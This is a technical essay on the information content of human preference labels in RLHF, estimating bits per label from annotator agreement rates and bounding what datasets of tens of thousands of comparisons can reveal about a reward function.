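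Selection seems to help less when the aim is to train the language model itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection in a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) that keeps generating new responses during training, and found little or no benefit over random choice. Its rule picked prompts by entropy and then kept pairs with a large predicted gap. The paper attributes the result partly to the variety of the new responses, which means random choice already draws from good pairs, and partly to what the models had learned in pretraining. It tested only one rule, on small models, so it doesn't show that D-optimality would fail.

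### Why filtering out close pairs often helps

Most recent experiments on filtering support choosing pairs with large gaps, which seems to contradict the advice to compare pairs with uncertain outcomes. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a model trained with DPO did poorly when the chosen response was only slightly better than the rejected one. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean reward and the rejected response was one above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 34.63% of comparisons after a correction for length. Training on pairs with larger gaps worked significantly better, although pairing the best response with the worst wasn't the best strategy.

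*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sampled subsets of 5,000 pairs with different score gaps and also found that larger gaps gave faster training and higher win rates. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar result for image generators. It made four images per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on different choices from the six possible pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest gap worked best, training on all pairs came second, and training on pairs with small gaps made the model worse.

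Differences in what was known beforehand explain much of the conflict. In these experiments, a scoring model had already estimated both rewards. A pair with a small score gap is probably close, so its label is nearly a coin flip and removing it loses little information about the direction. If people would judge the gap to be 0.1, about 47% of them would disagree with a correct label. Active selection looks for pairs that might be close but might also have a large gap in an unknown direction. When filtering uses a reliable score, the score has already resolved that uncertainty.

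Fisher information measures how precisely a reward is estimated, but the experiments report win rates, which measure the quality of a trained model's text. Under DPO, a pair with a large gap usually also provides a better example to follow. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that performance improved as the chosen response's reward increased, provided that the rejected response was suitable. That benefit comes from the text of the chosen response, not from the information in the label.

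Theory and practice also differ in how the model treats a nearly random label. The theory assumes that many labels constrain a limited number of weights, so errors average out. A large network trained repeatedly on one label per pair can instead memorise each result. If the true gap is 0.1, the loss on a correct label is 0.64, but the network can reduce it to 0.02 by giving the pair a gap of 4. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't correct for this at the start. When training begins from the reference model, every pair has the same weight in the first update, whatever its score gap.

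That paper also shows why filtering experiments are hard to interpret. Raising the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 cut its dataset from 148,764 pairs to 1,815 and changed the mix of responses. The paper included no unfiltered run. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* avoids the difference in size by using subsets of 5,000 pairs, but comparing them doesn't show whether adding close pairs to a set of clear ones would help.

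Filtering by difficulty differs slightly from filtering by gap. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked examples by the loss of a model that hadn't trained on them and found that training on a selected 50% of the data beat the alternatives on three benchmarks. A predicted tie has a loss of 0.69, so a higher loss means the model favoured the response that the label marked as worse. These examples might be labelling errors, but reversing the labels of the hardest 40% brought only marginal gains. Reversal should have helped a lot if most of those labels were wrong and hurt if most were right, so a roughly even mixture would fit the result. Near-ties would also produce such a mixture. Larger models benefited more from the difficult examples, so at least some of them seem to contain something learnable.

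A filter that keeps only large gaps could also remove the trade-offs. In the example with detail and brevity, a response that is better by 2 units on both features has a gap of 4 and passes the filter, but its label carries no information about which feature matters more. The trade-off with x = (3, −3) does carry that information, but the filter removes it. A model trained on the remaining pairs could do well on a general benchmark and still handle conflicts between the two features badly. Consistent with this concern, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* cites an earlier finding that removing difficult pairs hurt DPO on tasks that test trustworthiness. It recommends training on the clear pairs first and keeping the close ones.

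## How many bits do real human labels carry?

Published agreement rates suggest that a human label usually carries between 0.2 and 0.6 bits about which response annotators prefer. The calculations so far assumed how widely reward gaps are spread. Agreement rates mostly replace that assumption with a measurement, because two annotators agree more often on a pair when its reward gap is large.

### From agreement to bits

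Suppose two annotators judge a pair independently, and each picks the first response with probability p. They agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + ½(2p − 1)².

Let u = (2p − 1)², which is 0 if the label is a coin flip and 1 if every annotator would pick the same response. If a is the agreement rate over many pairs, the average of u is 2a − 1.

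If both annotators are drawn at random from the same pool, p is the probability that a random member of the pool picks the first response on a given occasion. The formula therefore holds whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because each of them is inconsistent.

For a reader with no idea which response is better, a label on this pair carries 1 − h(p) bits. In terms of u, that is

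1 − h((1 + √u)/2) = (u/2 + u²/12 + u³/30 + …) / ln 2.

All the coefficients are positive, so the curve bends upwards (it is convex), and it runs from 0 bits at u = 0 to 1 bit at u = 1. The average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average, and the curve never rises above the straight line between its ends. Therefore

1 − h((1 + √(2a − 1))/2) ≤ average information per label ≤ 2a − 1.

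At 63% agreement, a label carries between 0.20 and 0.26 bits on average. The upper limit is 2a − 1, and the lower limit is 1 − h(0.755), where 0.755 is (1 + √0.26)/2. At 73% agreement, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 1 − h(0.839), or 0.36 bits, and an upper limit of 0.46.

| Agreement rate | All gaps the same size (bits) | Normally distributed gaps (bits) | Only unanimous pairs and coin flips (bits) |
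|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 73% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

With 63% agreement, the lower limit corresponds to a dataset in which every gap is about 1.1, and the upper limit to one in which 26% of pairs are unanimous and 74% are coin flips. Real data presumably fall somewhere between, and the range is narrow enough that the exact position hardly matters. The prior in Stanford's slides, which gave 0.22 bits per label, implies an agreement rate of about 64%.

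Extra annotators can narrow the range, but only if each pair gets at least four. Three annotators all agree with probability (1 + 3u)/4, so their agreement rate depends only on the average of u, which we can already estimate from two. Four all agree with probability (1 + 6u + u²)/8, so from their agreement rate we can also estimate the average of u², and therefore how unevenly the pairs divide into clear and close ones.

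### Published agreement rates

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports one of the lowest well-known agreement rates, about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. The team picked its most prolific workers and judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether their labels matched anyone else's.

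The 63% is the agreement rate between two different groups, so the conversion isn't exact. If researchers pick the first response with probability p and crowdworkers pick it with probability q, the agreement rate determines the average of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) across comparisons. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, in at least one of the groups, two members must agree with each other at least 63% of the time. The crowdworkers' labels could be less noisy than the 63% suggests if the two groups wanted different things.

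*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports how often labellers in the same group agreed with each other. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which converts to 0.36–0.45 bits. Another group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, or 0.44–0.55 bits. The paper also cites a rate of 73% (±4 points) for researchers in an earlier project on summarisation.

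The more recent rates are somewhat higher, though few are strictly comparable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people relabel its human-verified pairs. Without help from a language model, they matched the original labels 76% of the time in one set of results and 81% in another, which would correspond to 0.42–0.62 bits if these were ordinary agreement rates. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, but the formula doesn't apply because they had a third possible answer, "tie".

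NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. For binary labels that split evenly, kappa equals 2a − 1, so it would be the upper limit on bits per label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 across 40,476 samples, but this doesn't set a limit of 0.89 bits per label, because it uses a graded scale and a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Two annotators who narrowly favour opposite responses count as almost agreeing, although their binary labels would differ.

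Quality control can raise agreement a lot. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor reviewed every annotation at least twice. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, revised its initial criteria for harmlessness, which were judged too simple, and required 90% agreement on inspected batches. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

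By the formula, raising agreement from 65% to 90% roughly triples the information per label, from 0.23–0.30 bits to 0.70–0.80 bits. Some of the gain is probably real, because clearer instructions reduce careless variation. But annotators who learn a rulebook also agree because they apply the same rules, so some of the extra bits are about the rulebook. Reviewers who see and correct a label aren't judging independently of it either.

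Few datasets can be used to study how annotators' opinions divide. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at four and found that two couldn't be used, because one assigned a single participant to each conversation and the other had discarded the annotators' identities. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least 10 people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. That is enough overlap, although the annotators chose among four responses instead of two.

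One dataset Jha could use is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, but they used a five-point scale, so not all of these disagreements were about which response was better.

In the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but noise alone could produce about as many reversals. If all four people independently picked the better response 80% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners in 11% of the comparisons where each pair agreed. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by less than 3 percentage points.

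Asking the same person twice separates inconsistency within a person from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 judgements after three days, on answers to their own ChatGPT queries. They favoured the same response both times in only 68.0% of cases, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Some of the other cases weren't reversals, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time. But if the noise came only from differences between people, they would have repeated their choices nearly every time, so much of it seems to be within each person.

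### Agreement isn't the same as information about values

A shared bias raises agreement just as a shared value does. Suppose the two responses to every prompt are equally good but differ in length, and every annotator leans towards the longer one as if it were better by a gap of 1. Each annotator then picks the longer response 73% of the time, and two annotators agree 61% of the time. The formula would give at least 0.16 bits per label, although none of that information is about quality.

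A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't rule out bias in the labels. Xing shows that if a bias adds a fixed amount to each response's appeal, and annotators are equally attentive to every pair, a Bradley-Terry reward can represent the choice probabilities exactly. That reward is the deliberative reward (what people would conclude after considering everything relevant), scaled by attention, plus the bias. It ranks the worse response higher whenever the bias favors that response by more than the difference in quality that annotators noticed.

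Lambert's *Preference Data* lists several biases that occur in practice. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with the user, and the opening words of a response influence them disproportionately.

The strength of these biases varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the English part of Community Alignment, the chosen response was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so a preference for agreement can explain hardly any of the choices there. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% factors related to flattery. This is weaker evidence that the biases are small, because people don't usually report a bias they haven't noticed.

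Some labels may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and reports similar behaviour in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as maximally harmful and a reworded version as 0. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's harm ratings for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

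Random answers like these lower the agreement rate, so the conversion to bits already accounts for them, but not for people who consistently answer a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person would pass any test of consistency, and a pool of such people would have a high agreement rate.

They also found that the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if less consistent annotators really do tend to rate content as less harmful, averaging over more labels wouldn't remove that bias.

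### Close, or not noticed

An even split between two responses can mean that they are equally good or that annotators missed the difference. Xing's model of attention separates the two. It writes the log-odds of choosing the first response as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the gap in deliberative reward, β is how much of that gap gets through to the judgement, and η is a habit or bias that has nothing to do with the gap. The form comes from a theory in which attention is costly and people spend it where it seems worthwhile. For small gaps, the information a label carries about Δ is proportional to β².

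Suppose one of two medical answers contains a subtle but dangerous error and should lose by a gap of 4. If annotators notice only a fortieth of the difference, the effective gap is 0.1, and they choose the safe answer 52.5% of the time. Annotators who notice the full difference in a pair with a true gap of 0.1 choose the better answer at the same rate, so label entropy is almost 1 bit in both cases.

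More labels of the same kind don't help distinguish these cases, because the choice probability depends only on the product β × Δ (if η is known to be 0). Unless β is 0, enough labels would eventually show which answer is better, but the number required also depends on the product, so detecting the dangerous error takes about as many labels as settling the trivial difference. Xing therefore recommends treating near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs with suspicion.

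Anyone who knows the true gap can measure β directly. In the experiment with tilted bars, the experimenters had set the angles, so Xing could estimate how strongly each participant responded to a given difference. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per step for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time, giving 0.04 bits per label, and the most sensitive 94% of the time, giving 0.66 bits. A dataset that pools such people and treats their labels alike mixes labels that carry very different amounts of information.

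The experiment also recorded where people looked. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as the increase from a full step of real difference between the bars. As Xing notes, people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Response times are also hard to interpret, because they depend on difficulty as well as attention. Judging angles also differs from judging answers, because a person can see both bars at a glance but might overlook a false claim in a long response even if they read it carefully.

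Nobody sets the true gap between two chatbot answers, but there are rough substitutes. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), people see answers from two language models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often than casual users, who might choose at random, so the pattern of a user's choices indicates how attentive they are. This works only if the stronger model's answers are better in ways users care about.

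### When no single reward fits

If attention varies between pairs, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces the choices. Take Xing's example of three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Annotators find B's advantage over C easy to see and the other differences hard:

| Comparison | True gap | Gap implied by the choices | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
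| A against C | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The better response wins the majority in every pair. But under Bradley-Terry, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. That sum is 2.4, while A's actual lead over C is 0.4. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit has rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This ranks B first, although A beats both B and C. Collecting more labels would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

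Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training finds the rewards that minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true choice probabilities from the predicted ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. If the true probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, the minimum is zero and training recovers them. Otherwise, the best fit depends on how often each pair appears. In the example above, comparing A with B twice as often as the other pairs would put A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

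Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly whenever one process generates the chosen responses and an independent process generates the rejected ones. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. The model can therefore fit a dataset perfectly even if no human judged the responses, so a good fit isn't evidence that the reward measures human values.

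Xing tested how well a single reward fits real votes, using 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena and one score per language model. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly averaged 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached the observed level (p = 0.008).

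The Bradley-Terry model fits the labels imperfectly, but the misfit is tiny. Using the best single scores instead of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling noise. Both figures are far smaller than the uncertainty about how many bits a label carries. The evidence for misfit also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

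Xing does not claim that uneven attention caused the cycles. The votes combine many users and prompts, and one model could beat a second on coding questions while losing to a third on essays, which can produce a cycle even if every voter is fully attentive. The analysis also covers only the pairs that the platform selected. It rejects the assumption that each model has a single score, which is much stronger than the assumption that each response to each prompt has its own reward. Training a reward model requires only the weaker assumption, so the Arena result doesn't show that reward models fail in the same way.

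### Graded labels and ties

Many annotators give more than a binary answer, and developers then discard the extra detail. Lambert describes an early project that collected judgements on an eight-point scale and reduced them to binary labels for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the pairs in the other two.

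Discarding the grade can't add information to a label, and how much it removes depends on what annotators mean by the grades. Liu and colleagues assume that the average grade matches the share of the population that prefers the first response, with "slightly better" standing for 75%. In one version of their model, if 80% of people prefer response A, annotators answer "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, and never answer "B". For a reader who knows that the split is 80–20 but not which response is preferred, such a label carries 0.6 bits, compared with 0.28 for a binary label.

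Liu and colleagues prove that, if their assumption holds, finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, and replacing some training pairs with ties improved accuracy further.

Real annotators don't behave that neatly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" favoured it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". If every other outcome counts as a reversal, the first choice alone carries about 0.10 bits about the second, and the choice with its strength carries 0.11. Including strength therefore adds roughly a fifth to the information rather than doubling it, and there were so few judgements that the difference between the two grades could be due to chance.

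Unlike a single binary label, a tie label is evidence that the gap is small. But it has the same ambiguity as an even split, since an annotator who missed the difference will also call a tie. How often annotators call ties also depends on habit. In the aesthetic judgements collected for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never answered "tie" and others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, so at least some of their ties were probably on pairs where other people could see a difference.

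## How much can tens of thousands of comparisons transmit in total?

Fifty thousand comparisons can transmit at most a few kilobytes about the reward. Agreement rates of 63% to 73% imply 0.20 to 0.46 bits per label, so the total is at most 10,000 to 23,000 bits, or 1.2 to 2.9 kilobytes. The upper figure is about a page of plain text, or one bit for every 57,000 parameters of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion.

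Multiplying the number of labels by the bits per label gives a ceiling because the total information is

I(R; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) − [H(Y₁ | R) + … + H(Yₙ | R)].

Once the reward is known, one label doesn't help to predict another, so the labels' joint entropy given the reward is the sum of their separate entropies given the reward. Without knowing the reward, their joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it is lower whenever some labels help to predict others. The information the labels carry about the reward is the difference between these two joint entropies, so together they carry at most the sum of what each would carry alone.

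Labels that share the same noise are an exception, because together they can carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone, though never more than 1 bit each. For example, a test pair with a known answer carries no information about the reward by itself, but it can expose a careless annotator, and we can then discount that person's other labels.

### Four datasets in kilobytes

The reward-model data in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers 33,000 prompts. Each prompt has 4 to 9 ranked responses, which gives between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons in total. Xing analysed 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, of which 31% are ties, leaving about 39,700 with a winner.

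A larger set of votes comes from compar:IA, a website run by the French government where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It had collected over 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a July 2026 release with 641,277 rows, but each row is one turn of a conversation, and the release includes only about 208,000 reactions. Restricting the data to French and dropping ties left 137,293 votes.

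*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports gathering 40 million pairs in 2025 and training on 26 million of them. It describes the collection as the largest curated one of its kind, to the team's knowledge.

| Dataset | Labels | Ceiling (bits) | Ceiling (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes analysed by Xing | 39,700 | 7,900–18,200 | 1.0–2.3 |
| compar:IA, French votes with a winner | 137,293 | 27,500–63,200 | 3.4–7.9 |
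| InstructGPT, every pair counted | 198,000–1.19 million | 40,000–550,000 | 5–68 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million | 5.2–12 million | 650–1,500 |

The range of 0.20 to 0.46 bits comes from annotators working for AI companies, so applying it to visitors on a public website is a guess.

The last row is also misleading, in this case because language models produced most of the labels. People checked labels only in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and accumulated about a million pairs. The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs, which had no human labels to begin with, and added none. As with automatically built pairs, a reader who has the labelling model learns nothing new about people from its labels. Whatever the labels do transmit about human preferences came from the human-checked examples and the text the models had trained on. Even if every pair in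 the first stage had its own human label, which wasn't the case, the ceiling would be 25 to 58 kilobytes.

The second stage also kept all the pairs on which the project's best reward model was already confident, without relabelling them. A label that a model predicts with 98% confidence gives that model at most 0.14 bits, though it may still be useful for training another model.

Datasets with millions of labels therefore don't show that people made millions of judgements. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the largest recent human preference datasets released with models are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The agreement analysis for HelpSteer3-Preference covered 40,476 samples. Companies' private datasets may be much larger.

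### Rankings carry less than their pairs

A ranking of 9 responses yields 36 comparisons but carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits, because there are only 9! = 362,880 ways to order 9 responses. If the 36 comparisons were unrelated, they could carry up to 36 bits, but in a ranking some comparisons follow from others. For example, if the annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

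Noise lowers the limit further. Suppose an annotator forms one noisy impression of each response and sorts the responses by these impressions, and that the rewards and the noise are both normally distributed. Let S be the variance of the rewards divided by the variance of the noise. The ranking depends only on the differences between the 9 impressions, which 8 numbers can describe. Each of these numbers carries ½ log₂(1 + S) bits about the rewards, by the standard formula for a normally distributed quantity measured with normally distributed noise. The ranking is determined by these 8 numbers, so it carries at most 4 log₂(1 + S) bits about the rewards.

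S can be calculated from the agreement rate, because two annotators of this kind agree on a pair with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = S/(1 + S) is the correlation between their impressions. At 73% agreement, ρ is 0.66 and S is 1.95, so each of the 8 numbers carries 0.78 bits and the whole ranking carries at most 6.2 bits. Multiplying 36 comparisons by the 0.40 bits that a single label carries at this agreement rate would give 14.4 bits, more than twice as much. The difference nearly disappears for short rankings. With 4 responses, the limit is 2.3 bits, and 6 separate comparisons would give 2.4.

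InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings therefore carry at most 77,000 to 206,000 bits, or 10 to 26 kilobytes, depending on how many responses each one contained.

The overlap also causes problems in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset makes the reward model overfit, and that prompts with more responses dominate because they generate more pairs. The OpenAI team instead put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts as much as one with 6.

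*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to estimate a reward from rankings. One splits each ranking into pairs. The other treats it as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of 9, then the best of the remaining 8, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to e^r. If annotators do choose this way, both methods converge on the true reward as data accumulates. Splitting gives less precise estimates from the same large number of rankings because it treats overlapping pairs as independent.

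### A limit set by the number of features

Labels on different prompts can also carry overlapping information. In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs differed only in whether an answer included a relevant date, so one noiseless label determined the labels for all of them. The OpenAI team removed some of this repetition by dropping prompts with a long shared opening and taking at most 200 prompts from any user. But labels on two prompts with no words in common can still reflect the same preference for detail over brevity.

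To bound the total, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the reader knows the features but not the weights. Every label then provides information about the same d weights, so after a while each new label adds little to what the reader already knows.

The calculation needs a prior, so let the weights be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the feature differences x in each pair have a squared length of 4, so that the gaps w·x have a standard deviation of 2. With this spread, two annotators agree about 70% of the time, which is within the measured range, and a single label carries 0.33 bits. Let the pairs cover all the features evenly, and let a = n/d be the number of labels per feature.

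The derivation starts with how well one label can distinguish two sets of weights, w and w′, that predict gaps g and g′ for the same pair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, in nats, satisfies

D ≤ (g − g′)²/8.

This follows from treating the divergence as a function of g′ with g fixed. At g′ = g, the divergence and its slope are both zero. The second derivative is p′(1 − p′), where p′ = σ(g′), and this never exceeds ¼. The divergence is therefore at most ½ × ¼ × (g − g′)². For gaps of 1 and −1, this bound is 0.5 and the actual divergence is 0.46. Xing uses this inequality for the case where the gaps are δ and −δ.

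When the pairs cover the features evenly, (g − g′)² averages 4|w − w′|²/d, so the total over n labels satisfies

D(w ‖ w′) ≤ n × 4|w − w′|²/(8d) = (a/2) × |w − w′|².

The next step turns these divergences into a limit on the mutual information:

I ≤ −E_w ln E_w′ e^(−D(w ‖ w′)) nats,

where w and w′ are independent draws from the prior. This type of bound goes back to Haussler and Opper (1997), in *Mutual information, metric entropy and cumulative relative entropy risk*. The inner average is roughly the share of the reader's original possibilities that the labels can't rule out when the truth is w. A w′ that predicts nearly the same labels has a divergence near 0 and counts almost fully, while one that predicts very different labels counts for almost nothing. If a thousandth of the possibilities remain, the reader has gained about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits.

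*Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2017) gives a short proof. Let L be the log of the probability of the observed labels under w′ minus the log of their probability under w. The mutual information is exactly −E_w E_Y ln E_w′ e^L. The function ln E_w′ e^L is convex in L, so replacing L with its average over the labels, −D(w ‖ w′), can only lower the function's average. Because of the minus sign in front, the mutual information is therefore at most −E_w ln E_w′ e^(−D(w ‖ w′)). The proof covers a finite list of candidates, but it can be extended to continuous weights with an ever finer grid.

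What remains is to average over the normal distribution, which one can do for each feature separately. For a feature with true weight w,

E_w′ e^(−a(w − w′)²/2) = (1 + a)^(−½) × e^(−a w²/(2(1 + a))).

Taking minus the logarithm gives ½ ln(1 + a) + a w²/(2(1 + a)), and the average of w² is 1. Adding up d features,

I ≤ d × [½ ln(1 + a) + ½ a/(1 + a)] nats.

With 50,000 labels and 100 features, a is 500. Each feature contributes at most 3.108 + 0.499 = 3.607 nats, or 5.20 bits, so the total is at most 520 bits. The other entries below use the same formula, except those marked with an asterisk, which use the limit of 0.33 bits per label because it gives a smaller total.

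| Number of features | Most bits from 5,000 labels | Most bits from 50,000 labels | Most bits from 500,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 69 | 85 |
| 100 | 354 | 520 | 687 |
| 1,000 | 1,670* | 3,540 | 5,200 |
| 10,000 | 1,670* | 16,700* | 35,400 |

If 100 features describe the reward, 50,000 labels carry at most 65 bytes about it. Multiplying the number of labels by the information per label gives a looser limit of 2 kilobytes. Once every feature has plenty of labels, collecting ten times as many adds at most ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7 bits, per feature. With 10,000 features, there are only five labels per feature, so the labels repeat much less of the same information and the multiplication gives the tighter limit.

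These upper limits are somewhat higher than the true totals. A more direct estimate treats the reader's final uncertainty about each weight as normally distributed. For gaps with a standard deviation of 2, p(1 − p) averages 0.15, below its maximum of 0.25, so the labels provide a Fisher information of about 0.6a on each weight. The reader then learns about ½ log₂(1 + 0.6a) bits per feature. For 50,000 labels, the total is roughly 58 bits with 10 features, 410 with 100 and 2,500 with 1,000.

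On this estimate, with 100 features, the first label carries 0.33 bits and the 50,000th carries about 0.0014. Measured returns also seem to diminish. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses up to 300,000 machine-labelled comparisons and fits a curve that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The total information also measures how much worse someone predicts the labels when they don't know the reward in advance. Suppose a person predicts the labels one at a time, learning from each, and receives a penalty in bits that is larger the less probable they thought the label was. Haussler and Opper note in their technical report *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* that the mutual information is how many more bits of penalty the best such predictor accumulates, on average,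 than someone who knew the reward from the start. With 10 features, this average difference is at most 69 bits over all 50,000 labels.

Chatbot Arena is a real case where d is known, when the aim is only to give each chatbot one score. Xing fitted scores for 32 models to 15,001 votes. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so d is 31, and the formula gives at most 160 bits, or 20 bytes. Multiplying the number of votes by 0.33 bits would give about 5,000 bits. Just ranking the 32 models takes 118 bits.

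The number of features that describe human values is unknown. Counting the words for values wouldn't give it, because two values that always favour the same responses count as one feature here, and a feature that rarely differs between responses adds little information. The total information is highest when labels are spread evenly across features, because each feature's contribution levels off as it gets more labels.

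Lambert calls preference data "sparse in count relative to the complexity" of what it represents. That would be true of 50,000 labels if they had to represent 10,000 features, but not if they had to represent 10, since there would then be 5,000 labels per feature.

### What this many bits can settle

Fano's inequality turns a number of bits into a limit on what anyone can identify. If M candidate reward functions are equally likely beforehand and the labels carry I bits about which one is true, then every method picks a wrong one with probability at least

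1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Naming one of M candidates takes log₂ M bits, so a reader who has received far fewer will usually be wrong.

Suppose there are 100 features and each weight has one of 1,024 evenly spaced values, with the same spread as before. Then there are M = 1,024¹⁰⁰ candidates, and log₂ M is 1,000. With this prior instead of the normal prior, the same calculation gives a limit of about 497 bits for 50,000 labels. The chance of picking a wrong candidate is therefore at least 1 − 498/1,000, or about 50%. The actual chance is nearly 100%, because the standard error of each weight would be about 0.06 and the values are only 0.003 apart.

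With 8 possible values per weight instead of 1,024, the values are 0.44 apart, more than 7 standard errors. A good method would then get all 100 weights right about 99% of the time. So 50,000 labels can single out one reward function from 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. That is 300 bits, enough to specify roughly how much each of 100 considerations matters.

This example depends on the candidates predicting noticeably different labels. Xing proves a version of Fano's inequality that makes this dependence explicit by replacing I with a sum over the labels. Each label contributes the largest divergence between any two candidates' predictions for it. If the candidates' gaps for a pair never differ by more than 0.5, each label contributes at most 0.5²/8, or 0.031 nats. Picking the right one of a million such candidates with at most a 5% chance of error then takes at least 398 labels.

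Xing's version also holds when earlier labels determine which pair comes next. Active selection can find pairs on which the candidates disagree more, but the same limit applies.

### Error rates for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues ask how accurately one can estimate the d feature weights. They analyse maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

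average squared error of the fitted gaps ≤ C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n),

where the average is over the pairs in the dataset and C is a constant. (If the pairs leave some weights undetermined, the full statement adds a small correction.) The squared error is therefore proportional to d/n. Twice as many features need twice as many labels for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many labels.

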